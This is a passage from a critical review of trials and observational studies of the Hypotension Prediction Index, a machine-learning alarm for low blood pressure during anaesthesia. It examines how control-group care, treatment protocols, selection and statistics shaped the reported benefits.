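The 57 percent reduction is also hard to reconcile with the overall result. If treating after an alarm reduced hypotension by that much, and anaesthetists acted on 45 percent of alarms, total hypotension should have fallen by about a quarter (0.57 × 0.45 = 0.26). According to NICE, the trial had 80 percent power to detect a reduction of about 20 percent, yet the two medians were identical. The calculation is crude because some alarms precede far more hypotension than others, but it suggests that ignored alarms do not fully explain the overall result.

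Patients in the index group of HYPE may have done better mainly because of the protocol and the extra attention, rather than the prediction itself. Only the anaesthetists in that group had a written protocol, a screen of extra measurements and an alarm that they were supposed to respond to. The anaesthetists could not be blinded to the group, so they also knew when the trial was testing their response to a new device.

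The review *One of the first validations of an artificial intelligence algorithm* credits the index with prompting anaesthetists to act "earlier, more often, and differently". A protocol can make anaesthetists treat more often and choose different drugs without any prediction, and a MAP alarm at 72 mmHg would also make them treat earlier.

The control group in the American trial may have received unusually good care. Pilakouta Depaskouale, Archonta and colleagues (2025) say in *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* that the trial's anaesthetists were instructed to avoid hypotension in both groups. This would have left less hypotension for the index to prevent. It would also mean that clinicians can reach a time-weighted average of 0.14 mmHg, close to the 0.10 mmHg in HYPE's index group, by watching the ordinary monitor carefully.

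The Amsterdam follow-up, HYPE-2, extended the test to heart surgery and intensive care. Its main outcome was the time-weighted average of hypotension during bypass operations, excluding time on the heart-lung machine, and then for up to eight hours on a ventilator in intensive care. The trials.co registration, *Hypotension Prediction 2 Study in Cardiac Surgery and Postoperative ICU Admission (HYPE-2)*, describes a flowchart for diagnosing the cause of a predicted fall in blood pressure, but leaves the timing and choice of treatment to the clinicians. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning Tool With Treatment Protocol* (2025) again tested the index and the protocol together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

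Edwards has sponsored a larger heart surgery trial with the same limitation. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial* lists a planned 350 patients and a control group treated without a protocol, and describes the trial as active but no longer recruiting. According to Edwards Lifesciences' *The HPI Care Trial*, the main outcome is the average duration of hypotension after the heart-lung machine stops, both in the operating room and in intensive care.

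### What the control patients received

Most of the smaller trials agree with HYPE. NICE summarises a German trial by Schneck and colleagues in patients having hip replacements, with 25 in the index group and 24 receiving routine care. Significantly fewer patients in the index group had any hypotension, and the group spent a smaller share of the anaesthetic with hypotension. The index group had a similar advantage over 50 earlier patients, but this comparison is weaker because it was not randomised and other aspects of care may have changed in the meantime. Edwards funded this trial too.

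Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, studied 99 patients having moderate- or high-risk surgery. Anaesthetists in the index group followed a protocol for giving fluids, vasopressors or inotropes when the index reached 85. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg in that group and 0.50 mmHg under standard care. *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, the pilot trial that calculated area in an unusual way, also found less hypotension with an alarm at 85. Its protocol allowed anaesthetists to respond to an alarm by observing the patient, which should reduce unnecessary treatment.

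Lai, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, reported one of the largest relative reductions in hypotension, from 0.37 to 0.02 mmHg, in 60 patients whose operations lasted a median of about eight hours. Treatment began when the index rose above 85 in the index group, but only when MAP fell below 65 mmHg, the threshold for hypotension, in the control group. The trial is good evidence that early treatment prevents hypotension but weak evidence for the index, because almost any rule for treating earlier would probably have led to less hypotension than in the control group.

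The caesarean trial has the same problem and a further one. Abd Halim, Masdar and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, randomised 100 women having planned caesareans under spinal anaesthesia in Kuala Lumpur and analysed 96. All the women wore a finger cuff, but the researchers hid its monitor in the control group. Anaesthetists in that group relied on an arm cuff, which took readings every minute until the birth and every three minutes afterwards. They mostly waited for a MAP below 65 mmHg before giving a vasopressor. Anaesthetists in the index group saw the continuous pressure and followed one protocol when the index was between 50 and 84 and another when it was higher.

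The median time-weighted average was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it, and the median duration of hypotension was 2.0 minutes compared with 13.3. The women in the index group also had much less nausea. But unlike the control group, they also had continuous monitoring, treatment before hypotension and a threshold far below the usual 85. Abd Halim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the index from that of continuous monitoring. They also list a preventive phenylephrine infusion among the known ways to avoid hypotension in caesareans, but the control group's standard protocol did not include one.

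The finger cuff guided treatment in the index group and measured the outcome in both groups. If a finger cuff read too low, anaesthetists in the index group could treat the patient until its reading recovered. Anaesthetists in the control group used arm-cuff readings to guide treatment, so an error in the finger cuff could remain in that group's results.

Abd Halim and colleagues mention a second caesarean trial, by Shih and colleagues (2026), that addresses part of the problem by comparing the index with continuous finger-cuff monitoring as well as arm-cuff readings. They interpret its results as showing that the index adds benefit beyond that of continuous monitoring. Shih's group treated hypotension with norepinephrine instead of phenylephrine and ephedrine.

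Control care was much stricter in the spine surgery trial by Pilakouta Depaskouale and colleagues at a hospital in Athens. The operations were long, and the patients lay face down, which reduces the return of blood to the heart. In the index group, the anaesthetist had to respond within two minutes of an alarm at an index value of 85. In the control group, anaesthetists used an arterial line with ordinary monitoring and were told to watch closely and keep MAP from falling below 65 mmHg. The researchers enrolled 85 patients and analysed 77.

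The main outcome, the time-weighted average of hypotension, had a median of 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.15 mmHg without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). With the index, patients spent significantly less total time in hypotension (4 minutes versus 11.2, p = 0.019) and had fewer episodes (a median of two versus four, p = 0.030).

These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a reduction in hypotension with the index. Most other trials used two-sided tests, which can also detect an increase and give roughly double the p-value. With a two-sided test, the p-value for duration would be about 0.04, still just below the usual limit of 0.05, but the p-value for the number of episodes would be about 0.06.

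The table arranges the trials by how much hypotension the control group had. The figures are median time-weighted averages.

| Trial | Patients | Alarm threshold | Control care | With the index | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abd Halim and colleagues, caesareans | 96 | 50 and 85 | Arm cuff, treatment mostly below 65 mmHg | 0.24 mmHg | 1.67 mmHg |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 85 | Standard care | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
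| HYPE | 60 | 85 | Standard care, aiming for at least 65 mmHg | 0.10 mmHg | 0.44 mmHg |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | 85 | Treatment only below 65 mmHg | 0.02 mmHg | 0.37 mmHg |
| Pilakouta Depaskouale and colleagues, spine surgery | 77 | 85 | Instructions to avoid hypotension | 0.10 mmHg | 0.15 mmHg |
| Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues | 214 | 85 | Instructions to avoid hypotension | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |

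Hypotension in the index groups was fairly similar across trials, at 0.02 to 0.24 mmHg, but in the control groups it ranged from 0.14 to 1.67 mmHg. The apparent benefit of the index therefore depended mostly on the control group. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because there is less hypotension to prevent when the control group has little. But in the two trials where anaesthetists had instructions to avoid hypotension in both groups, control patients had about as little hypotension as the index patients in two other trials, HYPE and Tsoumpa's.

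Comparisons between trials are not randomised, and the patients, operations and drugs all differed. Pilakouta Depaskouale and colleagues nevertheless draw a similar conclusion about their own control group, suggesting that its anaesthetists prevented hypotension by watching MAP alone. They add that the index may be useful mainly where hypotension is common. They did not record every response to an alarm, so ignored alarms may also have reduced the benefit in their trial.

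### The index compared with goal-directed therapy

To separate the effect of the index from that of the treatment protocol, researchers need a third group that receives the protocol alone. Akbari, Koch and colleagues (2025) included one in a pilot trial at the university hospital in Giessen, Germany, reported in *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*. They randomised 75 patients having major surgery of the face, jaw, mouth or throat to usual care, goal-directed haemodynamic therapy (fluids and drugs given by a written protocol tied to measured blood flow and pressure), or the same therapy guided by the index.

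The protocol had three main steps:

- If stroke volume variation was above 12 percent, the anaesthetist gave 250 millilitres of a colloid, a fluid whose large molecules help to keep it in the bloodstream.
- If the heart's output was still below the patient's own level when awake, the anaesthetist started dobutamine to strengthen the heartbeat.
- If output was sufficient, or the patient was already receiving dobutamine, and MAP was 70 mmHg or lower, the anaesthetist gave a vasopressor.

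Anaesthetists applied these steps throughout the operation in the group without the index, and when the index reached 80 in the index group. In the usual-care group, they had no protocol but aimed for a MAP above 65 mmHg. All three groups had an arterial line and a continuous MAP display, so the comparison did not depend on better pressure monitoring.

The table gives medians for the 74 patients analysed.

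| | Usual care | Goal-directed therapy | Goal-directed therapy with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes of hypotension | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes in hypotension | 46.0 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Time-weighted average | 0.39 mmHg | 0.08 mmHg | 0.07 mmHg |
| Colloid | 500 ml | 1,250 ml | 1,000 ml |
| Dobutamine | 0 mg | 79 mg | 47 mg |
| Norepinephrine | 509 µg | 1,220 µg | 590 µg |

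Akbari and colleagues conclude from separate comparisons with usual care that only the protocol with the index reduced hypotension significantly. For the duration of hypotension, the p-value was below 0.01 with the index and 0.16 without it. For the time-weighted average, the p-values were 0.01 and 0.06.

The conclusion does not follow from these results. If one treatment beats usual care significantly and another narrowly fails to, the two may still be equally good. The researchers would have to test them against each other to find out, and they report no such test for hypotension. The medians suggest that the index added little. Patients in the index group had 39 fewer minutes of hypotension than those in usual care, and patients treated with the protocol alone had 36 fewer.

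The upper quartiles for time in hypotension show a difference in favour of the index that the medians do not. A quarter of the patients who had the protocol alone spent at least 30.7 minutes in hypotension, compared with at least 15.3 minutes for a quarter of those with the index. The index might therefore have helped the patients who were hardest to keep stable. However, the upper quartiles for the time-weighted average were almost the same, at 0.31 mmHg with the protocol alone and 0.29 mmHg with the index.

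Groups of 25 cannot settle the matter. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference is roughly:

patients per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much individual patients vary. With 25 patients per group, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the trial to detect it, because 16 ÷ 0.8² = 25. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require almost 180 patients per group. The Giessen trial could therefore detect a large benefit over usual care, but it could neither establish nor rule out a modest benefit of the index over the protocol alone.

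Small groups can also differ by chance from the start. The average age was 62 in the protocol-only group, 66 in the index group and 69 in the usual-care group. In the index group, 76 percent of patients were in ASA class III, compared with 48 percent in the protocol-only group. Both differences could have made hypotension easier to prevent in the protocol-only group. Anaesthetists followed the protocol correctly 71 percent of the time with the index and 64 percent without it, so the results do not show what strict adherence would achieve in either group.

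The drug doses are better evidence for the index. Patients in the index group had about as little hypotension as those on the protocol alone, but they received less colloid, about 40 percent less dobutamine and about half as much norepinephrine. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the index helps anaesthetists treat patients who are about to become hypotensive instead of keeping everyone's cardiac output high. This is plausible because anaesthetists without the index had to correct a low cardiac output whatever the blood pressure was. But the difference in dobutamine between the two protocol groups was not statistically significant, and an alarm based on MAP might have reduced the doses just as much.

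Other trials have found that the index improves on goal-directed therapy. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* reports fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension with the index, and a lower time-weighted average, in patients having part of a lung or the oesophagus removed. Yoshikawa and colleagues (2024) compared the index with goal-directed treatment using a similar Edwards sensor without the index. According to Abd Halim and colleagues, who used the result to plan their own trial, the time-weighted average was 0.47 mmHg lower with the index, with a standard deviation of 0.80. For 30 patients per group, those figures imply a confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 mmHg.

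The index can add less to a protocol that already calls for early treatment. In Giessen, anaesthetists without the index gave a vasopressor at a MAP of 70 mmHg, before hypotension began. If a protocol focuses on blood flow and calls for a vasopressor only when MAP is below 65 mmHg, the index group will be treated earlier and is likely to do better. That benefit would come from earlier treatment, which a higher MAP threshold could also provide.

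None of the trials described here compared the index with a simple MAP alarm at 72 to 75 mmHg, although such an alarm predicts hypotension about as well. The Giessen protocol came closest with its threshold of 70 mmHg, but its anaesthetists first had to consider fluid and dobutamine. An older trial of 1,598 patients tested extra alarms, on a screen and by pager, for a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg, and found that they reduced neither hypotension nor time in hospital. Those alarms sounded when pressure was already very low, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an earlier alarm.

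A trial of the index against a MAP alarm would have to be large, because both groups would probably have little hypotension. With the standard deviation of 0.80 mmHg from Yoshikawa's trial, researchers would need about 1,000 patients per group to detect a difference of 0.1 mmHg. If the standard deviation were half as large, they would need about 250 per group.

### Signs of overtreatment

Anaesthetists can reduce hypotension by treating more patients, including some who do not need treatment. Most trials checked for this overtreatment by measuring hypertension, usually defined as a MAP above 100 mmHg for at least a minute. Tsoumpa and colleagues found that patients in the index group had more hypertension and received more phenylephrine relative to their body weight. In HYPE, hypertensive events did not increase, according to OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative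 hypotension* (2020). In the spine trial, patients spent a median of 13 minutes above 100 mmHg with the index and 10.5 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pilakouta Depaskouale and colleagues reviewed five studies that had examined whether using the index increases hypertension. Only two found an increase, which the reviewers judged too small to matter clinically. They suggest that clinicians know the dangers of hypertension and actively prevent it.

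A limit of 100 mmHg misses much of the treatment that patients may not have needed. If an anaesthetist responds to a false alarm by raising MAP from 75 to 90 mmHg, the patient receives an unnecessary drug but doesn't count as hypertensive. The doses are a better guide to overtreatment. In the caesarean trial, women in the index group received an average of 1,400 micrograms of phenylephrine, compared with 620 in the control group, but hypertension was very small and similar in both groups. Abd Halim and colleagues argue that the extra drug kept the vessels from relaxing. Some of it must have, given how much less hypotension there was, but the trial cannot show how many women received it for a drop in pressure that would never have happened.

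Across the trials of non-cardiac surgery, Felippe and colleagues found no clear difference in the use of phenylephrine or norepinephrine. Patients in the index groups received about 230 millilitres less crystalloid, a salt solution, and about 140 millilitres more colloid. These results do not suggest widespread overtreatment, but they may hide opposite changes in individual patients, such as earlier treatment for those who needed it and unnecessary treatment for others.

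### The pooled effect on hypotension

Felippe and colleagues pooled 11 randomised trials with 789 patients, published up to July 2024. Their table of patients lists only ten trials, but these account for all 789 patients. The search ended too early to include the spine, Giessen and caesarean trials.

| Outcome | Average difference with the index | 95 percent confidence interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
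|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted average | 0.23 mmHg lower | 0.10 to 0.35 lower | 86% |
| Minutes in hypotension | 16.2 fewer | 6.6 to 25.9 fewer | 90% |
| Area below 65 mmHg | 97 mmHg-minutes less | 51 to 143 less | 91% |
| Episodes per patient | 3.4 fewer | 1.4 to 5.4 fewer | 72% |

The reduction in the time-weighted average remained when Felippe and colleagues left out each trial in turn, so it does not depend on any single trial. Pilakouta Depaskouale's group had earlier pooled seven trials and found a similar reduction of 0.21 mmHg. The average benefit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

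Heterogeneity means that the trials disagree with one another by more than chance would produce. Statisticians first calculate Q, which measures how far the results of the trials scatter around their average, relative to the uncertainty of each result. If every trial were estimating the same effect, Q would be about equal to the number of trials minus one. The share of the scatter that exceeds this is:

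I² = [Q − (number of trials − 1)] ÷ Q

If the ten trials differed only by chance, Cochran's Q would be about 9. An I² of 86 percent means that Q was about 64. The trials were therefore measuring different effects, and the average of 0.23 mmHg may not apply to any particular hospital.

I² gives the proportion of the scatter that is not due to chance, but not the size of the differences in mmHg. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the trials as ten of equal weight, gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 mmHg between their true effects. In a new hospital, the effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 0.7 mmHg to an increase of about 0.2 mmHg. The confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.35 is much narrower because it describes only the average across trials. The wider range is also approximate, because the calculation assumes that hypotension is spread more evenly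 among patients than it is. Most patients have very little and a few have a great deal.

Felippe and colleagues suggest that differences in protocols, anaesthetic methods, patients and definitions of hypotension caused the heterogeneity. Differences in control care probably contributed too. They pooled Lai's trial, in which control patients were treated only after they became hypotensive, with the Maheshwari trial, in which anaesthetists had instructions to avoid hypotension. They also included the trials that used goal-directed therapy as the control, although they describe the control as standard care.

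The duration of surgery also affects the pooled minutes. In Frassanito, Giuri and colleagues' *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension* (2023), a trial in gynaecological cancer surgery, monitoring lasted a median of 253 minutes in the index group and 325 minutes in the control group, so the control patients had over an hour more in which to become hypotensive. Unlike a count of minutes, the time-weighted average corrects for this difference.

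Felippe and colleagues rated ten of the 11 trials as having a low risk of bias. These ratings measure how well researchers carried out their chosen comparison, so even a carefully run trial can have a control group that makes the index look better than it would elsewhere. Felippe and colleagues also calculated that the trials already include enough patients to establish a reduction in the time-weighted average of hypotension. Further small trials against usual care would make the estimate of the average reduction more precise but would not show what a particular hospital should expect.

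A hospital can estimate part of this by recording how much hypotension its patients have under current care. The HYPE investigators planned to do this in 40 patients, with the monitor covered, before randomising anyone. If the median time-weighted average is near 0.14 mmHg, as it was in the American control group, even preventing all hypotension would lower the typical patient's average by less than the pooled reduction of 0.23 mmHg.

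## Registries and other observational studies of the index in use

Most randomised trials of the index were small and took place in a single hospital. Observational studies cover care closer to routine practice, but their researchers usually did not control which patients were monitored with the index. That depended on the anaesthetist, the supply of monitors or the date of the operation. Patients monitored with the index had less hypotension in nearly all of these studies, but it is hard to tell whether the index was the reason.

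### The EU HYPROTECT registry

The largest European study is EU HYPROTECT, a registry of planned major non-cardiac surgery at 12 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. *Intraoperative hypotension when using hypotension prediction index software during major noncardiac surgery* (Kouz, Monge García and colleagues, 2023) analyses 702 of the 749 patients enrolled. Every patient was monitored with an arterial line and the index. The hospitals already used the index routinely, and staff treated patients without a study protocol.

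The main endpoint, the time-weighted average of hypotension, had a median of 0.03 mmHg, and a quarter of patients had 0.20 mmHg or more. Forty-one percent of patients had no hypotension. Patients had a median of one episode and spent a median of 2 minutes, or 1 percent of the operation, below 65 mmHg, compared with 7.8 minutes above 100 mmHg.

Kouz and colleagues compare the registry's 0.03 mmHg with medians of 0.14 to 0.50 mmHg in the control groups of three randomised trials, and infer that the index contributed to the low figure. They acknowledge that a registry without a control group cannot show that the index was the only reason, but it also cannot show that the index contributed at all. In the same three trials, the index groups had medians of 0.10 to 0.16 mmHg. The registry patients had the same software, so something else made their figure three to five times lower, and it could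 also explain some or all of the gap between the registry and the control groups.

There are several possible explanations. The registry excluded emergencies, sepsis and atrial fibrillation, and 57 percent of its patients were in ASA class I or II, the two healthiest classes. Hospitals that adopt the index early may also manage blood pressure more carefully. Recording began at the start of surgery, so it missed the fall in pressure that often follows the first anaesthetic drugs.

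The registry's protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index Software to Prevent Intraoperative Hypotension during Major Non-Cardiac Surgery*, also aimed to describe the causes of hypotension. The evidence on the causes is indirect. About 45 percent of patients received two types of drug to support the circulation, which Kouz and colleagues interpret as a sign that clinicians matched the treatment to the cause. It could also mean that the first drug had not worked.

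Within a week of surgery, 11 percent of patients had acute kidney injury, and 2 percent died within 30 days. Three percent had heart muscle injury, but this is probably an underestimate because hospitals ran the necessary blood test only when a clinician asked for it. Edwards funded the registry, helped design it and was its legal sponsor.

### The American study and its historical controls

*Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* (Bao, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an American study, compared its patients with a group from an earlier period. It enrolled 485 patients in ASA class III or IV at 11 academic hospitals, before non-cardiac operations expected to last at least three hours. Anaesthetists had the index for all of these patients but were free to ignore its alerts.

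The main analysis compared 406 of these patients with 22,109 who had long operations at the same hospitals in 2017. The 2017 data came from the Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group, an academic consortium that collects anaesthesia records from American hospitals. Bao and colleagues later added a comparison with patients who had surgery at ten of the hospitals during roughly the same period as the study.

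| | Patients from 2017 | Patients from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number without the index | 22,109 | 15,796 |
| Pressure data, patients with the index | Study monitor | Anaesthesia record |
| Pressure data, patients without it | Anaesthesia record | Anaesthesia record |
| Adjustment for differences between patients | None | Statistical weighting |
| Minutes in hypotension with the index | 9 (mean) | 9 (median) |
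| Minutes in hypotension without it | 25 (mean) | 15 (median) |
| Estimated reduction | 65% | 35% |

The estimate fell by almost half in a fairer comparison. The first comparison, which Edwards submitted to the FDA, used historical controls. These can exaggerate a benefit in three ways, and all three may have affected the result.

The study enrolled its first patient in May 2019, and anaesthetists may by then have been more concerned about hypotension than they were in 2017. If so, they would have prevented more of it even without the index. They also knew they were taking part in a study of hypotension, and Bao and colleagues accept that this may have made them treat it more aggressively.

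The patients also differed. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 8 percent of the study patients were in ASA class IV, compared with 19 percent of the 2017 patients. The study excluded people with serious valve disease or acute heart failure and required all participants to consent. The FDA summary describes the 2017 data as patient-level, but Bao and colleagues say they received only summary figures and so could not adjust for these differences.

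Pressure measurement also differed. Staff connected the study monitor after inserting the arterial line and disconnected it at the end of the operation, so it may have missed unstable periods as patients went to sleep and woke up. In the anaesthesia records, the study patients had a median of 9 minutes of hypotension, and a quarter had at least 20 minutes. The mean is usually well above the median in data this skewed, so the records probably show more hypotension than the study monitor, which recorded a mean of 9 minutes in largely the same patients. If so, part of the 65 percent reduction came from the change in measurement method.

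The counts of kidney injury show how large such an effect can be. The hospitals reported 17 cases among the study patients as adverse events, while the consortium's data contained 45. The two counts used different definitions, and the hospitals' count covered three days after surgery instead of seven.

In the second comparison, the reduction was 31 percent before weighting and 35 percent after. Weighting made little difference, so the fall from 65 percent must have come mostly from using the same period, similar eligibility rules and the same type of record for both groups. The 35 percent is the better estimate, but weighting cannot correct for the extra attention that study patients received or for characteristics that the hospitals did not record. Kidney injury occurred in 13.8 percent of patients with the index and 15.3 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due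 to chance.

### How patients came to have the index in smaller studies

Several hospitals have compared the index with FloTrac, an older Edwards sensor that calculates blood flow from the arterial line but does not predict hypotension. These studies avoid one weakness of the HYPE trial, because the comparison patients also had advanced monitoring and often a treatment protocol.

*Hemodynamic monitoring with Hypotension Prediction Index versus arterial waveform analysis alone* (Grundmann, Wischermann and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective study of 100 consecutive patients in Herne, Germany. Fifty were monitored with the index and 50 with arterial waveform analysis alone, depending on which monitor was available. Both groups had a treatment protocol. Kouz and colleagues report that the median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.27 mmHg without it.

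Staff who have only a few monitors usually choose where to use them, so allocation by availability is unlikely to be random. *Hypotension Prediction Index and Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension* (Runge, Graw and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same department, reports that anaesthetists considered the patient's risk, the type and length of the operation and the expected blood loss, as well as whether a device was free. Of 769 patients, 204 had the index. Emergencies made up 1 percent of that group and 23 percent of the others, who had only ordinary arterial-line monitoring.

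Runge and colleagues tried to correct for this with propensity scores. They estimated each patient's probability of being monitored with the index from recorded patient and operation details, then paired patients who had similar probabilities but different monitoring. Before matching, the median time-weighted average was 0.05 mmHg with the index and 0.20 mmHg without it. In the 136 matched pairs, the medians were 0.07 and 0.18 mmHg, so matching reduced the difference by about a quarter.

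Matching cannot account for anything the hospital did not record, such as an anaesthetist's sense that a patient would be hard to keep stable. The two groups may also have been treated differently. The abstract mentions a goal-directed protocol in both groups, but the methods section describes it only for patients monitored with the index. Those patients received a median of 6 litres of crystalloid, compared with 4 litres for the others.

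A Spanish study, *Real-world outcomes of the hypotension prediction index* (Solares, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), grouped 104 consecutive patients by the sensor used during their surgery. Both groups received fluids according to the hospital's protocol. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.09 mmHg with the index and 0.23 mmHg without it. Patients with the index also had about half as many complications on average and left hospital two days earlier. The groups had similar ASA classes and risks of kidney injury, but if the hospital gradually switched to the sensor with the index, any other improvement in care over that time would also have favoured the index group.

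Martín-Arrabal, Peinado and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive vs. Flow-Derived Haemodynamic Monitoring in Major Abdominal Surgery*, followed 101 patients in Granada during surgery. They call the study observational but also say they assigned patients "randomly", using a planned sequence to balance age, sex and type of surgery. A planned sequence is not random, and if staff can tell which monitor comes next, they can influence who receives it by changing the order in which patients enter the study.

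The groups differed somewhat. Bleeding was moderate or severe in 29 percent of patients with the index and 44 percent of those with FloTrac, and 49 and 63 percent, respectively, were in ASA class III. Patients spent an average of 17 minutes in hypotension with the index and 34 minutes with FloTrac. The groups did not clearly differ in respiratory or neurological complications, blood markers of heart and kidney injury, or length of stay.

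Vascular complications, which included heart muscle injury, arrhythmias and blood clots, affected 10 percent of patients with the index and 27 percent of those with FloTrac. Adjusting for time in hypotension raised the odds ratio from 4.4 to 5.3, although it should have weakened the association if the index had prevented these complications by preventing hypotension. With so few cases, the confidence intervals are very wide, and the difference between the groups may come from chance or from the patients' health before surgery.

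Szrama, Gezela and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, studied 100 patients having major surgery on the aorta, the body's main artery, at a hospital in Poznań, Poland. Anaesthetists chose the monitor according to preference and availability. The patients with the index were sicker, and 30 percent of them had heart failure, compared with 10 percent of those with FloTrac. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.22 mmHg with the index and 0.26 mmHg with FloTrac, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients with the index spent 18 percent of the monitored time with a pressure above 100 mmHg, compared with 9 percent for those with FloTrac, which suggests overtreatment.

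The type of surgery may also explain the small difference, because clamping and releasing the aorta can change blood pressure without warning.

*Beyond Mean Arterial Pressure*, a 2026 preprint on the same patients, found no link between kidney injury and either low blood flow during periods of normal pressure or the choice of monitor. Kidney injury affected 15 of 50 patients with the index and 19 of 49 with FloTrac. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.57 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.53), so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or moderate harm. A randomised trial at the same hospital, HYPE-AORTA, is under way.

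### How anaesthetists respond to the alerts

The index can prevent hypotension only if anaesthetists act on it, and in Maheshwari's American trial they gave no treatment after more than half of the alerts. *Impact of clinicians' behavior, an educational intervention with mandated blood pressure* (De Keijzer, Vos and colleagues, 2023) examined attitudes to low blood pressure at hospitals in York and Groningen. The researchers interviewed 27 clinicians and received completed questionnaires from 84, about a quarter of the staff they had asked.

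Most of the clinicians regarded hypotension as a priority and felt able to treat it, although they found this difficult in some patients, such as those with heavy blood loss. Some thought that short episodes did little harm, especially in younger people. They also reported that surgeons did not particularly encourage them to control blood pressure. An anaesthetist with these views might reasonably wait after an alert to see whether pressure falls.

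Of the 20 clinicians who then used the index, 14 rated it on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They found it easy to use (4.0) and were happy to continue (4.1), but were neutral on whether it improved patients' outcomes (2.9) or changed their own management (3.1). Their treatment did change, however, with 64 percent of patients receiving drugs that strengthen the heartbeat under the index and its protocol, compared with 34 percent under usual care.

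De Keijzer and colleagues also measured hypotension in three successive groups of 50 patients. The first had usual care. Before the second group was treated, staff attended training on the risks of hypotension and were told to keep MAP above 65 mmHg. The third group had the index with a treatment protocol. The median time-weighted averages of hypotension were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.04 mmHg, respectively. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but the third had significantly less hypotension than either.

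A researcher attended the operations in all three groups, so an observer's presence alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the groups were studied one after another, and only the third had step-by-step instructions for treatment. De Keijzer and colleagues conclude that clinicians need an early alarm as well as education. They did not test a MAP alarm at 70 mmHg, but say it should be compared with the index.

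*Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* compared 4,222 patients treated before and after a hospital raised the thresholds on its ordinary blood pressure alarms. The average proportion of low readings did not change, although patients were 16 percent less likely to have any MAP below 65 mmHg. In operations where hypotension was already frequent, it became more frequent. One suggested explanation is that staff had switched off or ignored alarms that sounded too often. A higher MAP alarm may therefore work less well in practice than in prediction studies, but this study has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison.

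The index may cause the same fatigue. In the matched patients in Herne, it reached 85 an average of eight times per operation, while the median number of hypotensive episodes was two, compared with three in similar patients without the index. If the index caused that difference, it prevented about one episode per patient, so at most three of the eight alarms would correspond to hypotension that happened or would have happened. The estimate is rough, partly because several alarms can precede one episode, but it suggests that an anaesthetist who treated every alarm would often treat unnecessarily.

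### Agreement with the randomised trials

The table shows median time-weighted averages from the studies that reported them.

| Study | What decided who had the index | With the index | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouz and colleagues | All patients had it | 0.03 mmHg | – |
| Grundmann and colleagues | Availability of monitors | 0.10 mmHg | 0.27 mmHg |
| Runge and colleagues, matched pairs | Anaesthetist's choice and availability | 0.07 mmHg | 0.18 mmHg |
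| Solares and colleagues | Sensor in use | 0.09 mmHg | 0.23 mmHg |
| De Keijzer and colleagues | Date of surgery | 0.04 mmHg | 0.15 mmHg (usual care), 0.11 mmHg (after training) |
| Szrama and colleagues | Anaesthetist's choice and availability | 0.22 mmHg | 0.26 mmHg |

As in the trials, there was usually less hypotension with the index in these studies, and the values with the index fall within the trials' range of 0.02 to 0.24 mmHg. The differences between groups, 0.04 to 0.17 mmHg, are smaller than in HYPE, whose control patients had more hypotension than any of these comparison groups.

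Agreement on the direction of the effect adds only a little confidence. The Dutch-British study and HYPE both combined the index with a protocol that the comparison patients did not have, so they could agree even if the protocol produced the whole effect. In the studies by Grundmann's and Solares's groups, both sets of patients had a protocol, but selection could account for the results. The small randomised trial in Giessen made a similar comparison and found almost no difference. Other randomised comparisons with goal-directed therapy favoured the index, however, so selection need not explain the whole difference in the studies by Grundmann's and Solares's groups.

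The evidence on complications is more mixed. Solares and colleagues found fewer complications with the index, but neither the Granada study nor *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a randomised trial in abdominal surgery, found a consistent benefit. Healthier patients or better care over time could explain Solares and colleagues' result even if the index had no effect on recovery.

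## Trials on kidney injury, other complications and death

Preventing hypotension is meant to reduce kidney injury, heart damage and death, but most trials of the index were too small to show an effect on these outcomes. If a complication affects 7 percent of patients, a group of 30 would have about two cases, and one more would raise the rate by half.

### The HYT trial

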